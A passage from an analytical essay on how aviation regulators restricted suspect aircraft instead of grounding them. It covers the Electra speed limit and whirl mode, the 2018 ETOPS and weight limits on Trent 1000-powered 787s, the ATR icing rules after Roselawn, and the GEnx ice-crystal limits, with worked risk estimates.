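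2. A gust or an abrupt manoeuvre tilts the spinning propeller. Because the propeller acts as a gyroscope, it moves at right angles to any force that pushes on it. If a gust tilts it up, the mount pushes back and the propeller swings left, then down, then right, then up again. This circling wobble is called whirl mode.
3. On a sound mount the wobble dies out at once. On a weakened mount it can grow, and as it grows it damages the mount further.
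4. The wobble slows as it widens, from about five cycles a second to about three.
5. The wing naturally twists at about 3.5 cycles a second and bends at about two. A wobble at three cycles a second is close enough to both to drive the wing, and the wing's movement feeds the wobble in turn.

According to the Board, the wobble could grow, slow down and couple with the wing's motion in 20 to 40 seconds. The Braniff evidence fits this. Six people indoors heard a loud noise before they saw a fireball. After allowing for the time the sound took to reach the ground, investigators calculated that the noise had started about 33 seconds before the fire. When they played recordings to the witnesses, the closest matches were the sounds of jets and of propellers turning at supersonic speed.

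Airspeed matters because the air pushing on a tilted propeller adds energy to its wobble, and this push grows with speed. The mount and surrounding structure absorb that energy, so below a certain speed the wobble fades. Damage lowers that speed. The Board reported that with an undamaged mount, whirl mode could not shake the wing at any speed below about 486 knots, which is 120% of the design dive speed of 405 knots. If the mount lost roughly half its stiffness, whirl mode became dangerous within the ordinary cruising range. Flying slower also reduces the force of the gusts that start the wobble or break the mount.

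The cause of the damage to the mounts is less certain. The FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra*, a later review of the accidents, attributes it to hard landings. Pilots accustomed to older airliners cut the power well above the runway, which on the Electra removed the propellers' airflow over the wing and made the aircraft drop. A hard landing could break an upper engine mount without making the engine sag, so a normal walk-round would not reveal the break.

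The Board was more careful. It thought earlier damage to the Northwest aircraft's wing, or to the wing and the outer engine housings, was most probable, but it found no positive proof. It had no record of a hard landing by the Braniff aircraft. The only rough handling it found was a badly flown stall recovery on a training flight a week before the crash, and it did not think this had caused damage. The wobble explains how each aircraft lost a wing, but not how an engine mount became weak on the Braniff aircraft, which had flown 132 hours.

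The re-examination also showed that Lockheed's original design calculations had left out significant loads on the wing ribs, so the Board had been right, in the dispute over the clips, to suspect that the damage was a sign of a larger problem. Lockheed still maintained that the wing had good margins even with a skin panel fully detached from more than one rib, and its calculations tended to rule out a role for limited rib damage in the crashes. The Board replied that only shaking a full-size damaged wing could settle the question, which nobody had done.

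The March inspection order had concentrated on the ribs too. Airlines also had to do Lockheed's standard inspection for severe turbulence, which may have covered the engine supports, but the FAA did not single them out, and nobody knew in March where inspectors should look.

### Whether 225 knots had an engineering basis

Holden calls the limit arbitrary and says the FAA imposed it to give the public more confidence. That is partly fair, because on 25 March nobody had a theory of the failure or a calculation that produced the figure of 225 knots. The FAA took the speed at which it believed both aircraft had broken up and subtracted 50 knots. It also argued that a slower aircraft could reach a safe speed sooner if it ran into unexpected turbulence. These arguments were reasonable, but they would have supported a limit of 215 or 235 knots equally well.

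Engineering support for the limit came in September, when Lockheed (1960) stated in a description of its repair programme that its tests showed the coupling between propeller and wing would be "damped out" at 225 knots or less, even with a damaged engine installation. This is the best evidence that the limit worked, but Lockheed had an obvious interest in the result. The speed it gave was also exactly the one the FAA had already chosen, which suggests that the engineers checked the existing limit and did not look for the speed at which the danger began.

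Other tests put that point somewhat higher. When engineers loosened an outer engine on the wind-tunnel model, the wobble became unstable above about 260 knots, the speed at which the Northwest aircraft had broken up. The 225-knot limit therefore left a margin of about 35 knots, and the never-exceed speed of 245 knots left about 15. A more badly damaged mount could have reduced both margins.

The 275-knot limit was inadequate by the same test. It was above the speed at which the model became unstable, and it stayed in force for five days. If the FAA had kept it, airlines could have obeyed the restriction and still flown in the conditions of both crashes.

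### The redesign and the end of the limit

Airlines remained limited to 225 knots for almost eight months after the cause was known, while Lockheed designed, tested and won approval for a repair. Lockheed called the work the Lockheed Electra Action Program, or LEAP, and estimated that it would cost the company $25 million.

Lockheed wanted to stop the wobble from growing even after part of the engine support had failed, and to strengthen the wing against the turbulence loads it had underestimated. It added four mounts to each engine, so that the others would hold if one broke, and replaced the single brace on each side with a V-shaped one. Only the outer engine units had caused trouble, but Lockheed changed all four so that airlines could still swap them between positions. It fitted thicker skin panels to the wing, added diagonal members to nineteen ribs, and replaced rivets in many of the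 rib clips with steel fasteners. The changes added about 1,400 pounds to each aircraft.

On 4 October 1960, with the limit still in force, an Eastern Air Lines Electra crashed on take-off from Boston and 62 people died. Holden writes that there were new calls to ground the type. According to Time's *More on the Electro*, the FAA and the Civil Aeronautics Board agreed that starlings had choked the engines. The wings had not failed this time, and no limit on cruising speed could have prevented the crash. In December the Board recommended research into making all turbine engines more resistant to birds.

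The FAA approved the modified Electra on 30 December 1960 and announced on 5 January 1961 that the speed limit no longer applied to modified aircraft. Time reported that Lockheed's pilots had flown about 100 hours of tests while FAA inspectors watched. In the hardest test, the pilots wore parachutes and dived an aircraft with a deliberately weakened engine mount at 418 miles an hour, and the vibration did not appear.

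Only four modified aircraft had reached the airlines by then, and the speed limit still applied to the others. Airlines planned to keep even the modified aircraft below top speed until most of their fleets were ready, so they could run one timetable. Lockheed delivered the last modified Electra in July 1961. In 1964 the FAA changed its design rules to require manufacturers to consider how the failure of a part such as an engine mount would affect flutter.

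According to the FAA, whirl mode has not caused an Electra accident since. Holden reports one suspected case in the 1978 crash of a US Navy P-3B Orion, a patrol aircraft developed from the Electra.

### How much the missing third crash proves

No Electra lost a wing while the speed limit was in force. How much that means depends on how many losses the earlier crash rate would have produced over the same period.

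The Northwest aircraft flew 1,786 hours in 241 days, or about 7.4 hours a day. If the other Electras flew as much, and the fleet grew steadily from nothing in January 1959 to 115 aircraft in March 1960, total flying up to the second crash was about 183,000 hours. The same method gives 67,000 hours by the end of September 1959, but the airlines had flown nearly 80,000 by then, so 200,000 is a better round figure for the whole period. During the restricted months, the fleet grew from 115 aircraft to the 165 that Time counted in January 1961.

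| Period | Aircraft in service | Days | Estimated flight hours | Wings lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 1959 to 17 March 1960 | 0 rising to 115 | 430 | 200,000 | 2 |
| 20 March 1960 to 5 January 1961 | 115 rising to 165 | 291 | 300,000 | 0 |

Two wing-failure crashes in 200,000 flight hours is a rate of one per 100,000, and nobody survived either. The FAA's present guidelines allow no passenger service for any period at that level of risk. At the same rate, the expected number of such crashes in the restricted fleet would be three, and the chance of having none by luck would be about 5%. Airlines may have flown their Electras less when the aircraft were slower and emptier. If they flew a third less, the expected number falls to two and the chance of none rises to about 14%.

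These percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they are calculated as if the earlier rate were known, when it rests on only two crashes. A fairer method is to assume that the limit had no effect and that the two losses fell at random within the 500,000 hours. The chance that both would fall in the first 200,000 is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If there was less flying during the restricted months, the chance is about 25%. The unmodified aircraft flew perhaps another 100,000 hours at limited speed in the first half of 1961, also without losing a wing, and including those hours lowers the 16% to about 11%. So even if the limit had no effect, the chance of a clean record like this one was between about 11% and 25%.

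Even if the danger did fall, the speed limit was only one of several changes. Airlines inspected every aircraft, and inspected them again after each hard landing. Pilots were also learning to land the Electra properly, and if the FAA is right about what broke the mounts, better landings alone would have reduced the number of damaged aircraft.

The case for the limit therefore rests mainly on wind tunnel tests and Lockheed's other tests, which showed that a wobble that could destroy the wing at cruising speed would die out at 225 knots. The absence of a third crash is consistent with those results but could not have proved them.

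Quesada did not have the test results when he refused to ground the Electra. Between 25 March and 12 May, when Lockheed announced the cause, the fleet flew about 44,000 hours. If the new limit and the inspections had done nothing, the chance of at least one more wing loss in those seven weeks would have been a little over one in three. On the same assumption, the pause the Board asked for in April would have avoided only about a one in ten chance of a loss.

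## Range limits on twin-engine airliners

A range limit shortens the time that a twin-engine aircraft may have to fly on one engine after the other fails. It does not prevent the first failure, unlike the Electra's speed limit, which the FAA imposed to stop another wing from failing. Every twin-engine airliner already has a range limit that airlines plan around, so a regulator can respond to a suspect engine by lowering it. In April 2018 the FAA cut the limit from 330 minutes to 140 for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines.

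### How minutes become distance

ETOPS (Extended-range Twin-engine Operational Performance Standards) are the rules for long flights by twin-engine aircraft. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2018-0084R1* (2018) applies the term to routes with a point more than 60 minutes' flying time from the nearest airport suitable for an emergency landing.

A twin-engine airliner can keep flying and land on one engine, but the longer it takes to reach a suitable airport, the greater the chance of losing the other engine on the way. Regulators therefore set a maximum diversion time for each combination of aircraft and engine, based largely on how reliable the engines are. They also approve each airline, sometimes for a shorter time. The FAA had approved the 787 for 330 minutes on one engine, but it cut the limit to 140 minutes for Trent-powered 787s because of concerns about blade failure, according to Australian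 Aviation's *FAA curtails Trent-powered 787 ETOPS flights over blade failure concerns* (2018). The change took 190 minutes from an airline that used the whole allowance, but only 40 from an airline approved for 180.

Planners convert minutes to distance using the aircraft's speed on one engine in still air. One engine cannot hold a loaded airliner at its normal cruising altitude, so the aircraft descends to around 20,000 feet and flies more slowly. At 400 knots, it covers 2,200 nautical miles in 330 minutes and 933 in 140 minutes. Planners can draw a circle of that radius around every suitable airport, and the route must stay inside the circles. A 140-minute circle has 18% of the area of a 330-minute circle.

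San Francisco and Hilo, in Hawaii, are about 2,010 nautical miles apart, with no airport between them. At 400 knots, the midpoint is 151 minutes from either one. An aircraft with a 180-minute limit can fly straight across. An aircraft with a 140-minute limit cannot make the crossing, because any route would take it more than 140 minutes from both airports. The lower limit affects airlines much less over the North Atlantic, where airports in Canada, Greenland, Iceland and Ireland keep most routes within two hours of a runway.

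Planners also mark the entry point, where the flight first goes beyond 60 minutes from an airport, and the equal-time points. An equal-time point is the same number of minutes from two airports, so a diversion would take longest from there. The FAA's 2018 limits apply at both kinds of point.

### The fault in the Trent 1000

A jet engine compresses incoming air in stages, each with a ring of spinning blades. The fault was in the second stage of the intermediate pressure compressor on the Package C version of Rolls-Royce's Trent 1000. Broken blades and seals in the compressor and turbine had caused several of these engines to fail in the year before the directive, according to the FAA, and inspectors had found cracked blades in many others.

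Rolls-Royce found why the second-stage blades were at risk, and Boeing reported the finding to the FAA. Every blade has a natural frequency, and a force that repeats at that frequency makes the blade vibrate more and more strongly. At high thrust, in certain combinations of temperature and altitude, the airflow through the engine produced such a force. The vibration caused fatigue damage that could build up until the blade broke and the engine shut down.

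If only one engine had been at risk, the aircraft could have landed on the other. But when one engine stops in cruise, the crew normally raises the other to maximum continuous thrust, the highest setting it can hold without a time limit, and may keep it there until landing, possibly for hours. The blades resonate under these conditions, and the FAA noted that the danger was greater still if the remaining engine already had cracked blades.

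Engineers can multiply the chances of two engine failures to get the chance of both only if the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more likely. On these aircraft, the first failure raised the chance of the second.

### Why a shorter diversion was not enough

The effect of the time limit can be estimated with a simple formula:

chance of losing both engines on a flight = 2 × cruise hours × normal failure rate × raised failure rate × diversion hours

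The 2 is there because either engine can fail first. The normal rate applies to both engines until one stops, and the raised rate applies to the other engine during the diversion. Suppose the cruise lasts 10 hours, an engine normally fails once in 100,000 hours, and the remaining engine fails once in 1,000 hours at high thrust. The FAA gave no failure rates in its directive, so these numbers are invented.

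| Case | Failure rate of the surviving engine, per hour | Diversion | Chance of losing both engines on one flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1 in 100,000 | 5.5 hours | 1 in 91 million |
| Fault, old limit | 1 in 1,000 | 5.5 hours | 1 in 910,000 |
| Fault, new limit | 1 in 1,000 | 2.33 hours | 1 in 2.1 million |
| Fault, new limit, and lower thrust that cuts the raised rate tenfold | 1 in 10,000 | 2.33 hours | 1 in 21 million |

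In this example, the fault makes a double failure a hundred times more likely, while the shorter diversion reduces the risk only by a factor of about 2.4. To offset the added risk through diversion time alone, the FAA would have had to cut the limit to about three minutes.

On the same numbers, the shorter limit would have added only about two months of flying before the risk reached the FAA's guideline for airliner faults, which is three expected deaths. A fleet of 190 aircraft, each flying 13 hours a day with 250 people on board, would reach that level in about 44 days under the old limit and about 103 days under the new one, assuming that losing both engines over the ocean kills everyone. Rolls-Royce did not issue instructions for fitting redesigned blades until 6 December 2018, 233 days after the directive took effect, and airlines then had to fit them to hundreds of engines. If the surviving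 engine also failed ten times less often, the fleet could fly for almost three years under the new limit before reaching the guideline.

The formula overstates the risk because it assumes that the first engine always fails at the point farthest from an airport, and most of a flight is closer than that. It also doesn't show that the new limit adds no safety on routes that already stayed within 140 minutes of an airport, even though the fault makes those routes more dangerous too.

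The simple formula may also understate the benefit, because it treats every hour of the diversion as equally dangerous, while fatigue damage accumulates and makes later hours more dangerous. If the chance of failure grew with the fourth power of time, as it does on the curve that the FAA uses for fatigue cracks in aluminium, the shorter diversion would cut the risk by a factor of about 31. This applies only to blades that are undamaged when the diversion starts. Blades that had already been cracking for months would follow the simple formula more closely, and nobody could see their condition between inspections.

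### Limits on weight and temperature

The FAA also tried to reduce the raised failure rate itself by keeping the surviving engine away from the settings that made its blades vibrate. It capped the aircraft's weight, because a lighter aircraft needs less thrust to stay up. The caps depended on the forecast temperature, because an engine must work harder to produce the same thrust in hot air. They were lower still if icing was likely, because ice adds weight and drag.

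The limits below apply to a 787-9 with the Trent 1000-J2 engine and come from the FAA's second directive on the fault, AD 2018-09-05 (Federal Register, 2018). The directive gives temperatures in degrees above the standard atmospheric temperature, which is about −25°C at 20,000 feet.

| Forecast temperature at 20,000 feet | Maximum weight, no icing forecast | Maximum weight, icing forecast |
|---|---|---|
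| −25°C or colder | 239.9 tonnes | 206.5 tonnes |
| −15°C | 239.0 tonnes | 202.6 tonnes |
| −10°C | 230.4 tonnes | 195.1 tonnes |
| −5°C | 217.5 tonnes | 182.1 tonnes |
| 0°C | 204.6 tonnes | 169.0 tonnes |
| Above 0°C | ETOPS prohibited | ETOPS prohibited |

Planners had to check the aircraft's weight at the entry point and at every equal-time point. If the aircraft would be too heavy at any of them, it had to take off lighter. Planners also had to plan for a minimum altitude on one engine, between about 18,000 and 19,300 feet depending on the model and the temperature.

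In cold, clear air the caps barely restrict a 787-9, because it takes off at no more than about 254 tonnes and burns fuel before it reaches the entry point. At the other end of the table they nearly amount to a ban. An empty 787-9 weighs roughly 130 tonnes, and 290 passengers with their bags add about 29. A cap of 169 tonnes leaves about 10 tonnes for fuel, enough for perhaps two hours. An airline facing that forecast would have to leave people behind, find a route closer to land or use another aircraft type.

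The FAA prohibited ETOPS altogether for aircraft with engine ratings A2, C2 or E2. It did not explain why these ratings were worse or how engineers had derived the weights.

The FAA put these limits together quickly. Its first directive, AD 2018-08-03, took effect on 17 April 2018, the day it was published, and gave operators three days to revise their flight manuals. On 20 April the agency approved corrected tables from Boeing as an alternative method of compliance, and on 26 April made them mandatory through the second directive. One correction was for the smaller 787-8. For several engine ratings, the first table had allowed the aircraft to weigh up to 525,100 pounds at the entry point, more than its maximum take-off weight of 502,500 pounds, so the cap had no effect in cold air. Most of the other changes were small. The FAA considered the first set of limits acceptable for safe flight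 until the new ones replaced them.

### Engines with new blades

Two regulators acted because the engine and the aircraft had different states of design. EASA, responsible for the Rolls-Royce engine, ordered blade inspections, and the FAA, responsible for the Boeing aircraft, restricted its routes.

EASA based the inspection deadline on where the aircraft flew. If the second-stage blades had made 300 flights or more and their last inspection was out of date, an aircraft on ETOPS routes needed an inspection before its next such flight. On shorter routes, the operator generally had 50 days. The main danger was a long diversion, so the same blades could safely go longer without inspection on an aircraft that stayed near airports.

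EASA also ordered an inspection after any flight that might have caused the damage. If an aircraft flew for more than 30 minutes below 25,000 feet with one engine shut down or at reduced power, mechanics had to examine the other engine before the next flight. In October 2019 EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0248* (2019) raised the altitude to 28,000 feet and dropped the 30-minute minimum, but allowed five flights before the inspection. It also required an inspection of both engines after a loss of cabin pressure.

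Regulators soon made an exception for nearly new blades, which have had little time to accumulate damage. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2018), a message to other countries' regulators, explained that from 19 April an aircraft could fly ETOPS routes without the new limits if both engines had new or refurbished blades. Both had to qualify because either one might have to power the aircraft alone. The exception lasted until an engine had made 300 flights, which takes a long-haul aircraft five to seven months at one and a half to two flights a day.

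In January 2019 the FAA extended the range limits to 787-8s with an older version of the engine, Package B. According to the notice in the Federal Register, Rolls-Royce had found the same vibration in those engines, though less severe. Some 787-8s have one Package B engine and one newer version, and these had to meet the limits for both. No aircraft on the US register had Package B engines, but the directive mattered abroad because the United States is the 787's state of design.

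### The redesign and its own flaw

In May 2018 Rolls-Royce moved its planned supply of redesigned parts forward from 2019 to late 2018, according to AINonline's *Trent 1000 Woes Continue for Rolls-Royce* (2018). In December it issued instructions for fitting the new blades. In January 2019 EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2018-0084R2* (2019) ended the repeated inspections for engines fitted with them.

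In October 2019 EASA issued a further directive that set new inspection intervals for all the remaining engines. From 15 December that year, engines with the old blades needed the same checks whether or not they were used on ETOPS flights. This change affected only EASA's inspection rules. The FAA had labelled all three of its directives interim, but it is unclear when it lifted its own limits on range and weight.

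The redesigned blades then turned out to have a weakness of their own. Individual blades differ slightly as manufactured, and so do their natural frequencies. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2020-0240* (2020), the spread could be different from the one assumed when the new blades were certified, so some might not have enough margin against strong vibration. For engines that had not yet received the redesign, EASA ordered operators to install the new blades in specified kits at the next major workshop visit. This changed the repair that would end the inspections on those engines, nearly two years after EASA had first approved one.

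### What the limits cost airlines

The FAA estimated that complying with its first directive would cost US operators $1,190. This covered one hour of work at $85 an hour to put new pages in the flight manual of each of 14 US-registered aircraft. The FAA gave the same figure for the second directive. The estimate is accurate for the paperwork but leaves out the cost of following the new limits, including unsold seats, cargo left behind and longer routes.

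The estimate also covers only a small part of the fleet. In its message to other regulators, the FAA counted about 262 affected aircraft and 21 operators worldwide, including All Nippon Airways, British Airways, Ethiopian Airlines and Air New Zealand. About one in twenty of the aircraft was on the US register. AINonline's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reports that Rolls-Royce counted only 380 Package C engines in service. That is enough for 190 aircraft, so the worldwide figure may include some that the first directives did not cover.

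The engines themselves caused the most visible disruption. Australian Aviation reported in April 2018 that airlines had already parked 787s while waiting for inspections, repairs or replacement engines, which were in short supply. Virgin Atlantic leased Airbus A330s that had flown for the failed airline Air Berlin, and Air New Zealand hired aircraft with crews from the Portuguese charter company Hi Fly. Most inspected engines passed and stayed in service, but a Rolls-Royce spokesman would not tell AINonline how many. Rolls-Royce spent hundreds of millions on redesign and on compensation for grounded 787s, according to AirInsight's *Higher wear on XWB-84 different from Trent 1000 issues*.

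These costs are not a fair measure of the range limit, because airlines would have faced the same shortage of engines if the FAA had left ETOPS alone. An aircraft with a cracked blade could not carry passengers on any route. The limit added a separate burden, which was greatest for airlines that crossed large oceans. It also made the shortage harder to manage, since an airline could not freely send any available 787 to a remote destination.

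### Two suspect engines on one aircraft

Two engines can also fail together because they share a weakness, even if losing one puts no extra strain on the other. Engines of the same age and design may wear out at about the same time. A regulator can reduce this risk by controlling which engines are paired on an aircraft, without requiring any repairs.

Suppose a suspect engine is 100 times as likely to fail as a healthy one. Under the formula, an aircraft with one suspect engine is then 100 times as likely to lose both engines as an aircraft with none, and an aircraft with two suspect engines is 10,000 times as likely. Swapping one engine between an aircraft with two suspect engines and an aircraft with two healthy ones cuts their combined chance of a double failure about fifty-fold, from 10,001 times the chance for a single aircraft with healthy engines to 200 times. The expected number of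 single failures stays the same because the same four engines are still flying.

EASA used rules of this kind on the Trent 1000 for other faults. Corrosion was weakening some of the engine's turbine blades, so EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2018-0139* (2018) set a number of flights after which an affected engine could no longer share an aircraft with certain others, citing the risk of both engines shutting down in flight. For a seal fault, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2018-0094* (2018) bars operators from flying an aircraft if both its engines fall under the same 20-flight requirement.

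The clearest case is the emergency directive EASA issued on the Airbus A320neo in February 2018, after some of its new Pratt & Whitney engines shut down in flight or forced crews to abandon take-off. The suspect engines all had a recent change to a part of the high-pressure compressor. Aircraft with two of these engines could make at most three more flights, while those with one could keep flying but not on ETOPS routes.

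EASA let aircraft with one suspect engine keep flying because a double failure would also require the healthy engine to fail, and it shortened the permitted diversion time to reduce that risk. Aircraft with two suspect engines were grounded, because if one engine failed, even a short diversion would depend on another with the same suspected defect. Airlines could return these aircraft to service by replacing one engine, but the aircraft would still be barred from ETOPS routes.

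India's regulator judged the remaining risk differently, and in March 2018, after another engine shut down in flight, it grounded A320neos with even one of the suspect engines. The ban on ETOPS would have done little for passengers on flights within India, which are rarely far from an airport.

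## Altitude and weather limits

Some faults are dangerous only in certain weather or above a certain altitude, so a regulator can let the type keep flying in other conditions. These limits are meant to prevent the dangerous event, unlike the 787's range limits, which shortened the time a crew might have to rely on one weakened engine. Engineers must know at least roughly what triggers the fault. Crews must be able to see the trigger or get a forecast of it, and they need somewhere else to fly, such as a lower altitude or a route around a storm.

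A crew can see at once from the altimeter whether they are above an altitude limit, but telling one kind of icing cloud from another is much harder. This difference determined how the FAA restricted the ATR regional airliners after a crash in 1994.

### The ATR and freezing drizzle

The ATR 42 and ATR 72 are French-Italian twin-propeller airliners. On 31 October 1994 an American Eagle ATR 72 flying from Indianapolis to Chicago circled in icing conditions with its flaps extended to 15 degrees for more than half an hour while it waited to land. During the descent the crew retracted the flaps, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled sharply to the right. It crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board.

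The ATR clears ice from its wings with boots, rubber strips along the leading edge that inflate to break the ice off. Small droplets in ordinary cloud freeze on or near the boots. Larger drops in freezing drizzle and freezing rain can freeze further back, and with the flaps at 15 degrees they can build a ridge behind the boots, where nothing removes it. When the crew retracts the flaps, the wing meets the air at a steeper angle and the ridge disturbs the flow over the ailerons, the hinged panels that roll the aircraft. ATR pilots move the ailerons without hydraulic power, so the disturbed air can push an aileron over, and the pilots have to overpower it through the control wheel.

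An ATR had rolled in a similar way near Mosinee, Wisconsin, in December 1988, and the crew recovered after losing 600 feet. According to the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994), the FAA then had airlines amend the ATR 42 flight manual to ban autopilot use in icing conditions and warn against long flights in freezing rain. The FAA later acknowledged that flight manuals gave crews no way to tell when icing exceeded what the aircraft could handle.

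The NTSB's report on Roselawn, *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), concluded that ATR had not fully disclosed what it knew about freezing precipitation, and that the French regulator had not supervised the aircraft type adequately. After ATR, the French regulator and the FAA objected, the NTSB changed its wording to a failure to give "adequate warning and guidance", David Learmount reported for FlightGlobal.

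### From a ban to a cue on the window

On 7 November 1994, a week after the crash, the NTSB urged the FAA to bar ATRs from known or reported icing until tests showed how ice affected the ailerons. The FAA imposed the ban a month later.

| Date | Limit on the ATR 42 and 72 in the United States |
|---|---|
| 16 November 1994 | No autopilot in icing conditions or in moderate or worse turbulence |
| 9 December 1994 | No flight into forecast or reported icing |
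| 11 January 1995 | Flight in icing allowed until 1 June 1995 for airlines that met four conditions |
| 11 June 1996 | Crews must leave icing conditions if ice covers a side window; larger boots within six months |

During that month the FAA recommended that airlines keep ATRs out of bad weather, but did not order it. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that American Eagle's pilots were reluctant to fly the aircraft in cold rain and that an airline passengers' association was urging its members to avoid ATRs.

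The December ban covered every kind of icing because nobody yet knew which kind was dangerous. FAA officials told The Virginian-Pilot (1994) that the ban would not shut down airlines that relied on ATRs, but would make them move aircraft. Ramon Lopez reported in FlightGlobal that airlines did send their ATRs to warmer climates. Passengers in the northern states and Canada lost flights. The FAA later wrote of significant cost, widespread disruption and damage to public confidence.

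Tests over the following weeks allowed the agency to narrow the ban. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Aerospatiale Model ATR-42 and ATR-72 Series Airplanes* (1995) describes an ATR 72 flying close behind a US Air Force tanker that sprayed it with supercooled water, which stays liquid below freezing until it hits something. Droplets of the sizes covered by the certification rules caused no trouble. Larger ones, which Lopez put at 180 microns, or about a fifth of a millimetre, formed a ridge of ice behind the boots during a 17-minute exposure. When the crew retracted the flaps, the aileron moved by itself.

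During these tests the pilots could control the aircraft using forces within the limits set by the rules. The tests therefore reproduced the cause of the Roselawn roll but not the loss of control. The FAA concluded that in airline service the same forces might cause a roll from which a crew could not recover.

The tanker flights also revealed a warning sign for crews. Large droplets left ice over much of the cockpit's forward side windows, which ordinary icing did not. This ice began to form within 30 seconds, at least several minutes before much had collected on the wings. A crew that watched the windows and flew out of the icing promptly would be clear long before the 17 minutes were up.

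On 11 January 1995, 33 days after imposing the ban, the FAA let airlines fly ATRs in ordinary icing if they did four things:

- revise the flight manual with ATR's new procedures
- train every ATR pilot to recognise the window ice and get out of the conditions that caused it
- set up an approved system for getting forecasts and reports of freezing rain and drizzle along the route
- on the ATR 72, remove a computer block so that crews could extend the flaps above the normal speed limit in an emergency

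Airlines still could not send an ATR into known or forecast freezing rain or drizzle, and crews could not use flaps while circling in icing. The FAA issued this order without first seeking public comment, using the same legal route it uses for urgent restrictions. It argued that keeping an unnecessary restriction during a comment period would harm the public interest. The Air Line Pilots Association, which had opposed lifting the ban, supported the new rules.

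The FAA set a deadline because it doubted the procedures would work indefinitely. It wrote that long-term operating limits "may not have the desired long term effect", partly because of how people behave under them, and that it preferred a design change. Airlines that had not fitted an approved modification by 1 June 1995 would again have to keep their ATRs out of all forecast icing.

### The larger boots and the limit that stayed

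The modification was a set of larger boots, which according to Lopez nearly doubled the protected area. US airlines had already fitted them when the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Aerospatiale Model ATR-42 and ATR-72 Series Airplanes* (1996) made them compulsory. The manufacturer supplied the boots free, and the FAA estimated labour, including the flap change, at $3,120 for an ATR 42 and $6,200 for an ATR 72. Its total of about $1.5 million is too high because it applied both figures to all 158 ATRs on the US register, instead of applying each figure only to its own model. The true total was between about $0.5 million and $1 million. The FAA called the cost of flying around severe icing "incalculable".

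The restriction remained after the redesign. Crews still had to ask air traffic control for priority and leave the icing conditions as soon as ice covered all or much of the unheated part of either forward side window, and they could not use the autopilot while the ice remained. All the lights that illuminate ice had to work before a night flight into icing. Canada's regulator asked the FAA to relax the same rule for de Havilland aircraft, so that some could fly with one light broken if the crew had a portable lamp. The FAA refused because a busy crew might have no time to use the lamp, and its reflections in the glass could disorient them.

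The FAA dropped the proposed ban on flying into forecast freezing rain or drizzle. One airline had calculated that the ban would have cancelled nearly 75% of its scheduled flights in January 1996, and other commenters said the forecasts were too poor to rely on. Under the final rule, a crew could take off towards forecast freezing drizzle and had to act only when the window iced over. This avoided cancelling flights because of bad forecasts, but it relied on crews to notice the icing and escape in time.

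The FAA applied similar procedures to other propeller aircraft with inflatable boots and unpowered ailerons. It issued 18 directives covering 29 models, including those for the ATR, according to FlightGlobal. Manufacturers objected that their aircraft had clean records, and De Havilland cited 6 million Dash 8 flights without an icing incident. The agency answered that no aircraft was approved to fly in droplets this large, so pilots needed to know when to leave these conditions, whatever the aircraft's record. Unlike ATR, the other manufacturers did not have to fit larger boots.

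### Crews who saw the ice

Crews in later ATR accidents noticed the ice but did not leave the icing conditions in time. The FAA recorded one incident in which an ATR stalled in severe icing and fell 4,000 feet before the crew recovered. In 2002 a TransAsia Airways ATR 72 crashed into the sea off Taiwan, the type's first fatal icing accident since Roselawn, according to Defense Daily's *The safety mantra*. The crew had added 10 knots to their speed, as the procedures required, but apparently skipped the other steps. The captain remarked on the severe icing only moments before the aircraft rolled past 60 degrees and spun down.

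On 9 August 2024 a Voepass ATR 72 stalled and fell in a flat spin over Vinhedo, Brazil, killing all 62 people on board. Brazil's accident investigators, CENIPA, found in their final report that the aircraft had departed with its airframe de-icing system inoperative and then flown into severe icing. The Straits Times' *Brazil report cites icing, pilot actions, safety culture in deadly Voepass crash* reported that the pilots commented on the ice and switched the system on and off, but did not carry out the required procedures after eight low-speed warnings and an alert that the aircraft was losing performance. They were also busy with routine radio calls and administrative work, according to the Associated Press' *Brazil probe shows severe icing contributed to 2024 plane crash* (2026).

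All three aircraft stalled, whereas the failure at Roselawn was an aileron movement, so these accidents are not evidence that the larger boots failed. They are evidence against relying on a crew to escape icing. The Voepass pilots could see the ice and received repeated warnings from the aircraft, but CENIPA suggested that a high workload may have kept them from absorbing those warnings. UKFSC's *ATR 72 Loss of Control in Flight* reports that CENIPA recommended, among other things, a review of how the aircraft ranks its icing alerts. CENIPA also found that Voepass staff routinely left de-icing faults out of the maintenance log, which no limit written for pilots could correct.

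### Ice crystals and the GEnx engine

Large thunderstorms carry water up to cruising altitude, where it freezes into fine crystals. The crystals bounce off a cold wing, but inside a warm engine they can melt and refreeze on the metal. Pieces of this ice can then break off and damage the compressor or put out the flame. The crystals reflect weather radar poorly, so a crew may see little on the display while flying through them.

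*FAA Warning* (Ausick, 2013) reported that the FAA had counted nine incidents in which General Electric's GEnx engines lost thrust. These engines power every Boeing 747-8 and some 787s. On 22 November 2013 Boeing notified the 15 airlines that flew them. It recommended staying at least 50 nautical miles from thunderstorms that might contain ice crystals, and Japan Airlines withdrew its 787s from two international routes, according to Freight News.

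Five days after Boeing's notice, the FAA prohibited flight in moderate or severe ice-crystal conditions, with immediate effect, and ordered engine inspections after any encounter the crew detected. According to ATW's *FAA warns GE-powered 747-8s, 787s could lose thrust in certain ice conditions*, the agency was concerned that several engines could permanently lose thrust and force a landing. All the engines on an aircraft fly through the same cloud, so their failures are not independent, and a range limit would have done little for a 787 that lost both engines at once.

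Crews could follow Boeing's 50-mile limit because the storm itself shows on radar, even if the crystals around it do not. The limit adds little flying when a storm is isolated. An aircraft that starts to turn 300 miles before the storm and rejoins its route 300 miles beyond it flies about 8 extra miles, or one minute. But an aircraft can pass between two storms only if they are more than 100 miles apart. Where storms form in long lines, as they often do in the tropics, there may be no such gap, and the airline has to take a much longer route or use another aircraft.

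Keeping that distance reduces exposure but does not rule it out, because wind can carry ice crystals well away from the storm. A crew may learn they are in the crystals only from indirect signs, such as what looks like rain at temperatures far too cold for it, or a faltering engine. The FAA's inspection requirement shows that it expected some crews to enter the conditions despite the ban. However, if a crew missed the encounter, nobody would inspect the engine.

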